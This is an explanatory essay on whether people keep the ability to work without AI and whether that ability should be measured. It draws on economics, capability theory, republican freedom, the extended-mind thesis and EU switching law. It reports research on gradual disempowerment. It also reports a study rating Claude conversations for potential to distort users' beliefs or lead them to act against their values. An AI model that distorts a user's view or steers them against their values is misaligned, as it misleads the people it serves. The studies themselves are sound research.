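# Unassisted ability as an exit option: can people still act without AI, and should that be measured?

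## What it means to be able to do without AI

Unassisted ability is a person's capacity to do a task without the machine that usually helps with it. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, where autopilots handle most of a flight but pilots must be ready to take over, and more recently among people who use satellite navigation. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the subject because one system may now help the same person write, program, read a medical result and answer a difficult message from a relative. After some years of this help, the person may still have the underlying skills, may have lost some of them, or may never have formed them. The dispute over how much this matters is partly factual, about what happens to skills that people stop using, and partly about what a person needs to have a real choice about whether to use AI.

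### Leaving as a source of influence

An idea from economics connects ability to choice. In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, later described the two as alternative responses to an unsatisfactory relationship, though one person may well use both.

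The option to leave has an effect even when nobody uses it. A firm listens to a large client's complaints about poor service because the client could go elsewhere. If the client plainly has nowhere to go, the firm loses little by ignoring them. But easy exit for some customers can also leave the rest with less voice. Hirschman's book describes how the Nigerian railway kept running badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. Hirschman argued that the shippers most likely to protest had already moved to trucks, and public money softened the loss of their business.

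Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, recast the theory as a game. Exit is costly in the model, and an organisation's leaders may prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is costly too, but it gives members a share of what the two sides gain by avoiding exit. The reasoning carries over fairly easily to an AI tool. Suppose a user's work is worth 20 dollars a month more with the tool than without it, and no rival sells anything similar. The provider can raise the price towards 20 dollars, or let the service decline by as much, and the user still has no reason to leave. If the advantage grows to 35 dollars, the provider can impose even worse terms. Few users bargain with an AI company individually. The company sets terms for millions of people at once, and the number who would leave restrains it. This is one reason to care about the unaided ability of a population as well as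 that of an individual.

An exit option is a way to stop using a tool or provider and still get an acceptable result. Effective choice is a choice among options that a person could actually carry out, not just options they are allowed to take. For example, users are free to close the chat window, but they may not be able to finish the work afterward.

### Gradual disempowerment, and why counting use is not enough

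*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which keeps them implicitly tied to human interests. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, the systems need people less and both kinds of influence shrink, even if no AI system seizes power and AI's abilities never jump suddenly. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The paper says the process could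 become irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues support this forecast with arguments about incentives and with historical parallels, such as states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Their forecast concerns whether institutions will still need people, while unassisted ability concerns whether people still need AI. Bargaining strength depends on both. A translator whose clients have all switched to machine translation has lost her leverage over them, however well she translates unaided, so retained skill could be at most a partial remedy for the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

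To detect whether such a process is under way, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content created by humans, and AI's role in legal processes and policy. Most of these metrics measure how much AI does. Their paper lists as an open problem how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

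*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would be glad of the help. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, self-reports, and checks on whether people can predict what a system will do. It also suggests testing people who approve AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. These proposals are brief and untested, but the objection to adoption figures seems right. For example, *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees reported using AI tools for clinical decision support, academic writing and research, but that figure doesn't show how much of this work they could do unaided.

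Looking more closely at what people do with AI gives a better but still incomplete answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It counted people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgments were not authentically their own, or their actions went against their values. Because transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, the study mostly rated the potential for such harm, using a language model as the rater. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in about 0.076% of conversations.

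The same study rated reliance and dependency on a four-step scale, ranging from users who treat AI as one tool among many and function normally without it to users who cannot function without it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic put severe reliance at about 1 conversation in 2,500. This figure does not estimate how many people could no longer manage alone, because the rater could only go by what users typed. Someone who says "I can't get through my day without you" registers on the scale, but a programmer who has forgotten how to debug has no reason to mention it. The researchers also first screened out conversations with little bearing on disempowerment as they defined it, such as purely technical ones, and software development made up roughly 40% of the conversations. Much of the use in which a professional skill might fade was therefore never rated for reliance.

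Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose a concept of disempowerment that concerns "outcomes, not capacities". On their account, a person who lets AI draft a public comment that misstates their position is disempowered, even if they could have written an accurate one. Someone who replaces navigating by the stars with satellite navigation has lost a skill without being disempowered. Asking users how they feel would not measure capacity either. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, approval was above the baseline for those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, but below it where users showed signs of having acted against their values on the AI's advice.

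### Level and gap

What neither adoption counts nor transcripts contain is a record of how the person does without the tool. Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI or automation removed. Assisted performance is how well the same person does the task with the tool available. The difference between them is the assistance gap:

assistance gap = assisted performance − unassisted performance

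Measuring how well people can do without AI takes more than one number, as an invented case shows. Ruth and Tomas both summarise contracts, and an examiner marks their summaries out of 100. Both first score 60 alone and 80 with AI. Two years later, Ruth still scores 60 alone but reaches 95 with AI because her tool has improved. Tomas's tool has not changed, and he still scores 80 with it but only 45 alone. The gap between assisted and unassisted scores has grown from 20 to 35 points for both of them, but only Tomas has become worse at working alone.

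| | Alone | With AI | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Tomas at the start | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Ruth after two years | 60 | 95 | 35 |
| Tomas after two years | 45 | 80 | 35 |

Ruth has lost no skill, but giving up AI would now lower her score by 35 points instead of 20, because her assisted score has risen by 15. Tomas faces the same loss because his unassisted score has fallen by 15 while his assisted score has stayed the same. An examiner who recorded only the gap between assisted and unassisted scores could not tell the two cases apart, and one who recorded only unassisted scores would conclude that nothing had happened to Ruth. The gap can widen even while someone's unassisted performance improves. If Ruth's unassisted score had risen to 65, her gap would still have grown from 20 to 30.

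Whether Ruth or Tomas could do without the tool depends on a third number, the standard the work has to meet. Fallback capability is the ability to reach an acceptable standard without the tool, either at once or after a stated period of practice. If clients accept anything above 55, Ruth has fallback capability and Tomas does not, unless he could get back above 55 with some practice. But clients who have grown used to summaries that score 95 may stop accepting anything below 75, and then Ruth loses her fallback capability too, even though her skill hasn't changed. Her position resembles relative disempowerment on the scale of a single job. A shifting standard is also a problem for anyone who hopes to set the acceptable level once and measure against it for years.

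The gap is only a rough measure of how much someone would lose by leaving, because a drop of 10 points may be trivial in one task and fatal in another. People who leave a tool may also lose stored files, habits and contacts, which a test of skill would not measure. Leaving AI altogether also differs from leaving one provider. If Ruth would score 90 with a rival product, she would lose 5 points by switching to it but 35 by giving up AI.

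### Losing a skill and never forming it

If disuse lowered Tomas's score from 60 to 45, his is a case of deskilling, which means losing a skill by not using it. Suppose Ines joined the same firm when it already used the AI tool. She scored 35 alone in her first week and scores 45 alone after two years. Hers may be a case of never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill that should have developed, because a tool did the work from the start. Tsim and colleagues make the same distinction in medical training and add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed competency that passes for real learning.

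Ines and Tomas have the same score today, so a single test would not distinguish them. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading for Ines, since it would show a gain of 10 points. To find her shortfall, an examiner would have to compare her with people who spent two years learning the job without the tool, who become scarce once everyone has it. Good assisted work would not reveal the shortfall either. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident who had an AI-generated clinical note, flawless in structure and detail, but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This anecdote cannot establish how common the problem is, but it illustrates that strong assisted performance can hide an unassisted level that nobody has checked.

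The difference also affects how each of them could stop relying on AI. Tomas might recover his skill with practice, and researchers can measure how much practice that takes. Ines has no skill to recover, so someone who can still do the work would have to teach her. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, that would make such teachers rarer. Once a task looks like a candidate for automation, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skill at it, even before the automation arrives. A profession could lose its ability to work without AI in this way even if none of its members got worse.

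### Where the disagreement lies

Some hold that a person's own ability is part of effective choice, so someone who could not do a task alone is not really free to refuse AI for it. They can draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who defines a capability as something a person is really able to do or be. Others say the exit option depends on access to alternatives, since a person who can turn to a competing provider, a colleague or a hired professional can drop a bad tool without having the skill personally. A third view is that losing a skill can be a reasonable tradeoff, with celestial navigation as a typical example. Sharma and colleagues qualify that example by arguing that the loss does disempower people when the skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on them.

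Evidence could help answer several of the questions that divide these positions. If reliance on automation barely erodes ability, people trade away less of it by relying on AI, and there is less need to protect it. If ability does erode but a week of practice restores it, an occasional refresher might be enough for Tomas, though not for Ines. Access to alternatives is worth less if they are prone to common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several apparently separate options at once, as might happen with two rival products built on the same underlying model. It is also unclear whether anyone can record the unaided competence of a whole population, rather than of a few hundred volunteers in an experiment, and somebody would have to decide which tasks to include. Evidence about how badly things go when people cannot do a task would inform that decision but could not settle it.

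## The view that own ability is part of effective choice

Ruth and Tomas, the two contract summarisers, both use AI every working day, and neither wants to stop. If clients accept any score above 55, Ruth could stop and Tomas could not, but anyone watching them work would see no difference. Those who count own ability as part of effective choice think the difference matters even if Ruth never stops using AI. They can draw on several political philosophers who wrote about hunger, disability and power, but they have to build the argument from that work, and in places go beyond it, because none of these philosophers set out to defend unaided skill.

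### Why an unused option matters

In his 1979 Tanner Lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen asked what a society should compare when it judges how well off its members are. Two common answers were satisfaction and resources. Sen considered a man with a physical disability who has as much income as his neighbours and, because he is cheerful by temperament, is just as content. Neither measure shows a disadvantage, but Sen thought the man still had a claim to help because he could not move about as others could. Both measures leave out whether a person can do certain basic things, such as get around, eat properly and take part in community life.

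Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person does or is, such as taking part in local life or being well nourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve functionings, whether or not the person takes it up. That opportunity depends not only on possessions but also on "conversion factors", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes as the personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn means into a functioning. Skill is a personal conversion factor. If Ruth and Tomas have the same contract, the same legal dictionary and the same afternoon, only Ruth can produce a summary that a client will accept.

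People's ability to convert resources into a decent life can matter more than the resources themselves. Wiebke Kuklys of Cambridge studied British families with disabled members and found that trouble converting income into a decent life contributed four or five times as much to their deprivation as low income did, according to the Mail & Guardian. A survey that counted only income would miss most of the problem, and a survey of people's access to tools and textbooks might also miss a good deal.

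Another of Sen's examples connects ability to choice. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) compares a person who fasts for political or religious reasons with a famine victim. Both may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat, and so has a capability the famine victim lacks. Sen also imagines a man called Kim who plans to spend Sunday at home. If somebody orders Kim to stay there and threatens to punish him badly for leaving, he ends up where he meant to be, but he has lost the chance to go for a walk, to change his mind, or to stay in because he chose to. Nobody has threatened Tomas, but unlike Ruth, he has to use AI to keep his clients, whatever he would prefer.

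Standard consumer theory has no room for this difference. It values a set of options at the value of the best option in the set, so removing the others costs nothing. For someone who prefers to work with AI,

value of {with AI, without AI} = value of {with AI}

and Tomas's lost skill is no loss for as long as his preference lasts. As Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, points out, Sen rejects this way of valuing options. Some critics side with the economists here. Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen argued for judging people's lives by what they actually achieve, since a life consists of what happens in it. Sen answers that choosing is one of the things that happen in a life. He adds that a society which has offered someone health care has largely met its obligation even if that person knowingly turns it down, which would make no sense if only the person's health counted.

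The unused option also has to be worth something. Sen asks whether Kim had other "significant alternatives", such as going for a walk rather than being thrown into the gutter. For Ruth, an alternative that loses her all her clients is hardly a significant one. Sen's 1985 Tanner Lectures on the standard of living help explain why the level of skill she needs can change. Being able to keep up with what other people are talking about is the same capability in rich and poor countries, but it requires more goods in a rich country where most households have a television. Similarly, making a living from contracts remains the same capability when Ruth's clients raise their standard, but it requires more skill.

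### Skill and circumstances

Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, uses "internal capabilities" in *The Central Capabilities* (2011) to mean a person's trained or developed traits and abilities. "Combined capabilities" are these together with the social, political and economic conditions in which the person can choose to use them. Many societies educate people to speak on political matters but then suppress what they say, so those people have only the internal capability. Elsewhere, a citizen may be free to criticise the government but never have learned to think critically or speak in public.

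Unassisted performance tests internal capability, but it doesn't establish that someone has an exit option. If Ruth's firm sets a quota of forty summaries a day, which nobody could meet by hand, she loses the combined capability to work without AI, even though her skill hasn't changed. A review of Nussbaum's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about the economist James Heckman, who uses the word "capabilities" for what capability scholars regard as only internal capabilities.

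Nussbaum also notices that the two sides affect each other. People usually acquire an internal capability by functioning in some way, and they may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. This is effectively deskilling, and it causes some difficulty for one of her main commitments, that governments should promote capabilities and leave adults to decide whether to exercise them. This works well for voting, since a citizen who skips three elections can still vote in the fourth, but a skill that fades has to be exercised now and then to remain an option. Protecting unaided ability among adults would therefore require asking them to practise unaided, and how much depends on how fast the skill fades. The difficulty is smaller with children. Nussbaum accepts compulsory education as a necessary prelude to adult capability, and the same reasoning would justify making pupils learn to write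 without AI even if they later decide never to do it again.

### Security and other people's power

So far the argument has treated an option as something a person either has or lacks. In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and De-Shalit (2007) examine how disadvantages accumulate in the same people's lives and propose "declustering" them. *On Jonathan Wolff's Philosophy of Public Policy*, an article in Japanese, summarises the resulting advice that governments should make people's functionings secure, protect those functionings from risk and, where one has already failed, give people a chance to recover by their own efforts. The article gives homelessness, drug addiction, unemployment and death as an example of troubles that form a chain.

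Both ideas carry over to unaided ability, though Wolff and de-Shalit were not writing about it. Suppose Tomas loses his job, and with it his employer's AI account, in the same week that he has to write applications, work out which benefits he can claim and read the small print of his lease. If he has used one assistant for all of these, he loses help with all of them at once, and each task he handles badly makes it harder to find work. Some ability to do these tasks unaided would keep his situation from worsening as quickly. So would a free chatbot or a patient friend, and whether people in his position typically have either is an empirical question.

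Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices. Someone who holds that power makes the person unfree even without using it. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* describes Pettit's leading example, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do nearly anything she likes. Pettit says she has free rein but is not free, because her husband could withdraw his permission at any time.

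Pettit puts this more exactly in the defence of Sen, where a person is free to choose between two options only if their preference is "decisive". It must determine what happens whichever option they prefer. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by coming to like prison. The preference must also be decisive whether or not powerful people happen to be kind, or a subject could become free by learning to flatter them. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who, on a whim, pays for excellent food supplies, teachers, hospitals and even public helicopters. His subjects do very well, and he may not mind if they decline the help. But he can withdraw everything whenever he likes, and Pettit concludes that his subjects have good prospects of functioning but lack the capability.

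Tomas seems to fail both conditions. He gets what he wants only as long as he wants to use AI, and on terms that the provider can change. But Pettit's theory concerns what other people can do to us, and a skill can fade without anyone's interference. In *A life of one's own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas (2013) describe the republican position as holding that lacking an option may be unfortunate, but being kept from it by somebody's potential intervention is wrong. The decline in Tomas's drafting skill is not itself domination, but a republican has reason to worry about it because it puts him under the power of whoever controls the tool.

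### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument with roughly these five premises, followed by the conclusion in line 6:

1. A choice to use AI for a task is effective only if not using AI for it is feasible for that person.
2. Not using AI is feasible only if the person could still reach an acceptable result.
3. Without AI, people reach that result through their own ability, through other people or other tools, or through some mixture of these.
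4. A choice is less effective if the alternative is insecure, or if somebody else could withdraw it at will.
5. For some tasks, a person's own ability is more secure than the outside help available to them, and harder for anyone to withdraw.
6. So, for those tasks, retained ability should count in judging how effective the choice is.

Sen and Nussbaum support premise 1 in its general form. Both hold that someone with only one feasible option has less freedom than someone who chooses the same option from several. An opponent may well resist extending this to a tool. Most people could not earn a living without electricity, but few think this makes them less free. A defender can reply with Hirschman's point that a provider has less reason to treat its users well if they cannot leave. That reply is sound, but it makes the option of refusing AI valuable as protection against bad terms, which is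 a narrower claim than Sen's about Kim.

Premise 2 follows Sen on significant alternatives and Nussbaum on justice, which she thinks requires bringing everyone above a threshold of combined capability. Neither wrote about standards set by clients or employers, so that part of the premise is also an extension of their work. Premise 3 only lists the available routes. Wolff and de-Shalit support the part of premise 4 about insecurity, and Pettit supports the part about withdrawal. Sen accepts that independence makes a freedom more robust, but denies that relying on help makes people unfree.

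The argument depends most on premise 5, and none of these authors argues for it. Pettit comes closest. Qizilbash quotes a list from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* of what a person needs to get by in a modern society without depending on anyone's beneficence. It includes reading, writing, basic mathematics, and knowing how to assert one's rights with the police, a spouse or a child's school. An AI assistant can now help with all of these, but Pettit presumably meant that people should be able to do them themselves. The list also includes a telephone number and a means of getting about, so it mixes skills with possessions and services. Premise 5 is also partly factual. A provider cannot revoke what Ruth knows, but she can lose it through age, illness or disuse, and no contract guarantees it.

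These premises don't support the much stronger claim that people have an effective choice about AI only if they can do the task themselves, because premise 3 leaves other routes open.

### Ability that comes from tools and other people

Sen would object to that stronger claim as well. In *The Idea of Justice*, he distinguishes direct control, in which people bring about a result by their own actions, from the broader power to have their preferences take effect through others. A doctor who follows the known wishes of an unconscious accident victim respects the patient's freedom, even though the patient decides nothing. Parents who could never set up a school themselves gain something real for their children when the state opens one. Tomas's capability set is the same, and includes getting a contract summarised, whether he can do it himself, software can do it for him, or a colleague will.

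Cohen accused Sen of holding an "athletic" view, in which people flourish only through their own exertion. Sen replied that he never intended this. Pettit agrees, arguing that freedom requires a person's preference to decide the outcome, and that the police can protect someone's freedom from muggers without that person doing anything. Advocates of unaided ability who cite the capability approach as if it favoured doing things oneself are therefore relying on a reading that Sen rejected.

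Whether a person's own skill is part of effective choice depends on how the functioning is described. Own skill is only one of several ways of "getting the contract summarised", but it is by definition part of "summarising the contract oneself". Nussbaum remarks that a society cannot produce combined capabilities without producing internal ones, but this does not establish which internal ability a task needs. For getting a summary, the ability to give an AI tool clear instructions might be enough. Choosing a description because it makes one's conclusion true does not justify the conclusion, so a defender of the view would have to show that people have reason to value doing the particular task themselves. That seems plausible for writing to a grieving friend and much less so for filling in a customs form.

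For most tasks, then, the case for own ability has to come from security or from non-domination. Security is the easier one to put in numbers. Suppose that an AI tool is available on a share *p* of working days, that it always gives an acceptable result when available, and that a fallback succeeds on a share *q* of the remaining days. Then

chance of an acceptable result = p + (1 − p)q

If the tool works on 98% of days, Tomas, who has no fallback, fails on 2% of them. A fallback that succeeds nine times in ten would cut this to 0.2%. The formula does not depend on where *q* comes from, so a colleague who succeeds nine times in ten adds as much security as a skill that does, unless she is likely to be unavailable when the tool fails, for example because she relies on it too. The view that access to other providers and people is what matters starts from this equality. Own ability adds more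 security than outside help only where that help tends to fail along with the tool.

Non-domination gives a more principled reason, but again not one specific to skill. Tomas might use his AI tool through an ordinary subscription that the provider can reprice or cancel. He might have a legal right to continued service at a regulated price, as many people have with water. Or he might run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on his own computer. He is equally unskilled in all three cases, but the provider has considerable power over him under the subscription, much less under the legal right, and almost none if he holds the files. Pettit counts this sort of protection as real freedom. He describes citizens as passively empowered when officials have to respect their preferences because the officials fear the public's reaction, because activists speak for the public, or because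 regulations make those who govern share the losses of the governed.

Regulation and ownership are thus alternatives to skill as remedies for domination, and for a tool as widely used as AI they may take less effort than keeping everybody in practice. Pettit allows that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, so a defender of the view can say that skill adds to it. How much skill adds depends on how good the other protections are. Unaided ability may be nearly all the leverage users have where providers face neither regulation nor much competition.

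### The case of assistive technology

A harder objection concerns people who ordinarily rely on a machine to act. Suppose a blind lawyer reads contracts with a screen reader, software that speaks text aloud, and uses an AI tool to describe scanned pages that the screen reader cannot handle. With both, she writes summaries that score 90. If an examiner removes both to test her unassisted performance, she scores 0 because she cannot read the contract, so her assistance gap is 90 points. Unassisted performance is therefore a faulty measure of effective choice, since it ranks her below Tomas, who scores 45 alone but writes worse summaries than she does when both have their tools.

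Sen used a similar case against Pettit. A disabled woman cannot leave her house without help. In the first version, nobody helps her. In the second, helpers always come, either sent by a social security system or volunteering out of goodwill. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen counts her as able to go out in both the second and third versions. Republicans, as he reads them, regard her as unfree in the second version as well as the first, because the help depends on others. Sen calls this a serious gap in a theory of justice, since it would imply that public support makes no difference to a disabled person's freedom. A test that removes the blind lawyer's software has the same flaw, because it treats a person with adequate support like a person with none.

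De Wispelaere and Casassas say that a better theory must give disabled people enough support for a decent life without lowering their standing, for instance by making them present themselves as specially dependent. It must also account for their interests from the start, rather than in a special clause added after everybody else has been dealt with. They add that stairs and narrow corridors, as well as legs that do not work, keep a wheelchair user from getting around. Similarly, the lawyer might not need image descriptions if courts and firms stopped sending contracts as scans.

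One reply is to exempt assistive technology, so that an examiner takes away Tomas's chatbot but lets the lawyer keep her software. This gets the two cases right, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. De Wispelaere and Casassas report that people seeking protection under the Americans with Disabilities Act must first establish that the law applies to them, and that many have failed because the legal categories are narrow. Nobody can decide who qualifies from the device alone, since a blind user and a sighted one may use the same app on the same page. An exemption is also the sort of special clause that De Wispelaere and Casassas warn against.

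A better reply seems to be that nobody takes a wholly unassisted test. Tomas sits his with glasses, a desk lamp, a dictionary and an alphabet he did not invent. An examiner who removes only the AI is treating the rest as part of Tomas. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what he could do should this provider fail him or turn against him, and the same purpose gives a fair test for the lawyer. The examiner removes the AI service in question, leaves everything she would still have, and sees whether she can reach an acceptable result with her screen reader, a rival image describer or a human reader she has a right to call on. No one needs a special category, and she may well do better than Tomas. But defenders of own ability who accept this test are now measuring fallback capability by any route, and unaided skill is only one contribution to it.

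A republican can add that the problem is the terms on which the lawyer has her tools. According to Qizilbash, Pettit thinks disabled people are especially exposed to domination, because someone who badly needs a particular helper will put up with petty interference and try to placate them. If a company can withdraw the lawyer's image describer with a month's notice, she has more to fear than most customers, and the remedy is a firmer right to the tool. Sen's example obscures this point by treating social security and volunteers as a single case. Volunteers can stop coming when they like, but officials may be required by law to help. On a fair reading, Pettit's theory can count the woman with a legal entitlement as free, and would then count as unfree only those who depend on goodwill.

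Qizilbash suggests how the capability approach could draw the line without mentioning domination. If relying on volunteers makes the woman lose her self-respect, she has one capability fewer than she would with her own staff. This is useful, but it depends on how people feel about being helped, and some feel no loss. Nussbaum, as Qizilbash reports, regards lopsided dependence as a normal part of human life and insists that carers need a decent range of capabilities of their own. This also applies when someone's exit option is another person. If Tomas could give up AI only because his wife would do his summaries in the evenings, he would gain some of his freedom by reducing hers.

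### Part of the choice, or a sign of it

If own ability is part of effective choice, losing it reduces that choice even when every other route stays open. If it is only evidence of effective choice, a low unaided score is a reason to check whether the person has other ways out, and finding adequate ones removes the concern. For tasks like summarising contracts, the second view fits the sources better, because Sen, Nussbaum and Pettit all allow that a person can have a capability through somebody else's work. Nussbaum even says that, for some people with cognitive disabilities, a surrogate may supply part of the internal capability, for example by voting on their behalf.

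But a person needs some ability of their own to choose at all. Pettit's account requires that the person's preference decide the outcome, which presupposes that they have one. Sen says in a footnote that any substantive understanding of freedom must include an adequate opportunity to reason about what one really wants. Suppose Tomas asks an AI system whether he should go on relying on AI, cannot assess the answer, and does what it recommends. A rival provider or a helpful colleague would not fix this, because they would only give him someone else's judgement to follow. The ability to weigh reasons about one's own life is therefore part of choosing itself, unlike a skill such as drafting. People need not exercise this ability alone, since they think better with advice and some need a great deal of support. Sharma and colleagues make much the same exception for skills that are integral to perceiving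 the world accurately or judging by one's own values.

No experiment can decide where that boundary lies, because it depends on what counts as choosing. But an experiment could test whether unaided performance is good evidence for everything on the other side of it. A researcher could follow people who have similar access to rival tools, colleagues and money but different unaided scores, and wait for a steep price rise or a long outage. If those with higher scores more often stop using the tool and still get acceptable results, unaided scores provide information that a list of alternatives does not. If the scores make no difference once the alternatives are equal, an examiner assessing whether people can leave could skip the unaided test and record the alternatives.

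## The view that access to alternatives is the real exit option

On this view, people are free to drop an AI tool if they have an alternative, and it matters little whether they could do the work themselves. Food is similar. Few people in rich countries could feed themselves from a garden, but they can still leave a bad supermarket because there is another one nearby. An examiner who took this view could record people's alternatives and skip the unaided test.

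Relying on other people's skill has also made people freer. In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten workers who split the job into steps made some 48,000 pins a day, and Smith was certain that none of them could have made twenty a day working separately. The time saved by dividing work allows people to become nurses or violinists. If keeping up one skill takes an hour a week, someone who relies on others for sixty things, from boiler repairs to tax returns, would need sixty hours a week to stay able to do them all alone, and would have very little choice about how to live.

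But shoppers are secure only because there are many farms, which rarely all fail in the same season, and because farmers keep farming. AI services and human experts may be less dependable.

### What an exit is worth

A person who gives up one AI service might turn to a rival service, an open-weight model on their own machine, a human professional, a friend, or a public office such as a free benefits advice desk. A rival service takes minutes to set up, but its owner can raise prices too. An open-weight model needs a fairly powerful computer and someone who knows how to run it. Professionals charge fees, friends get tired of being asked, and an advice desk may have a three-week queue and may not handle commercial contracts.

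A simple formula puts these options on the same scale as a person's own skill:

exit value = max(own unaided result, best reachable alternative − switching cost) − minimum acceptable result

The switching cost covers money, time, lost files and the trouble of learning something new, all converted into the units of the result. If Tomas would put up with a summary 6 points worse to avoid a particular move, that move costs him 6 points. A positive exit value means that he has an exit option. Tomas scores 45 alone, his clients accept anything above 55, and his other options might look like this:

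| Option for Tomas | Result | Switching cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own work | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Rival AI service | 78 | 6 | 72 |
| Open-weight model on his computer | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Freelancer who works without AI | 88 | 36 | 52 |
| Friend | 50 | 4 | 46 |

The rival service is the best of these, so his exit value is 72 − 55 = 17. If he practises until he scores 60 alone again, his exit value is still 17, because only the best option counts and the rival still scores higher. If the rival closed, the open-weight model would give him an exit value of 1, and his recovered skill would raise it to 5. If he had no AI at all, the freelancer would give him −3, and his skill would again raise it to 5. An advocate of access can therefore grant that skill is useful and still say that it adds nothing for anyone who has a better option.

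Converting everything into points obscures differences in what people can afford. The freelancer's fee takes 36 points off that option for Tomas, but it might take only 5 off for a senior partner in his firm, which would make the freelancer the partner's best option. Tomas also has to be able to judge the alternatives. If he can't tell a good summary from a bad one, he may switch to a service that scores 50 and not realize its summaries are poor until an angry client tells him. Judging a summary usually takes less skill than writing one, but a person still needs some ability to use the alternatives well.

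### The extended mind

A more radical argument denies that there is a clear line between a person's ability and their tools. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. They cite research on Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, so pressing the button replaces a mental step.

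Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. To see an exhibition, he looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art and walks to 53rd Street. Inga does the same from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Someone could take Otto's notebook away, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and drinking too much could disable her memory for an evening. For Clark and Chalmers, the information has to be easily available when it is needed.

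If Clark and Chalmers are right, an unassisted test of Otto, who relies on a notebook as his memory, measures the wrong thing. Removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, they write, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". They suggest that someone's beliefs might also be partly embodied in other people, such as an accountant or collaborator. But they accept that the brain's portable resources are interesting in their own right, and those are roughly what an unassisted test measures.

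The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. They also argued that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas notes on paper have meaning only because people give it to them. Robert Rupert proposed the more modest idea that minds depend heavily on their surroundings without extending into them. The access view doesn't depend on who is right, since a contract summary is just as good if it comes from outside Tomas's mind.

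The access view may be harder to defend if Clark and Chalmers are right. If Otto loses the notebook with his entries in it, a blank one is no use to him. The more a tool becomes part of someone, the harder it is to replace with another. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person, which is a reason to protect Otto's access to his own notebook.

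The idea may also apply only partly to AI. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can get at it easily, trusts what he finds there, and endorsed each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary. An AI assistant's stored notes about a user might meet all four conditions. But a user cannot have already endorsed a newly generated answer, and trusting one automatically is much riskier than trusting one's own notes.

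### Taking the notebook along

To switch notebooks, Otto would need someone to copy his entries across. Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, providers of data processing services (mainly cloud companies) must give customers similar help in moving to a competitor. A ban on switching charges takes full effect on 12 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, though it is unclear which related charges will remain lawful, or what a provider must do to deliver the "functional equivalence" that the Act requires. In the formula, such rules lower the switching cost. If Tomas's cost of switching to the rival fell from 6 points to 3, his exit value would rise from 17 to 20.

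The EU may soon weaken these duties. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would exempt smaller firms and providers of custom-made services from some of the switching rules. The exemption for custom-made services would apply to contracts signed before 12 September 2025, except those for basic computing infrastructure. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, it would not cover the rules that phase out switching charges. Greenberg Traurig says the amended text would also expressly let providers include proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, which would again raise the cost of leaving. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but they still had to settle the final text with the European Parliament.

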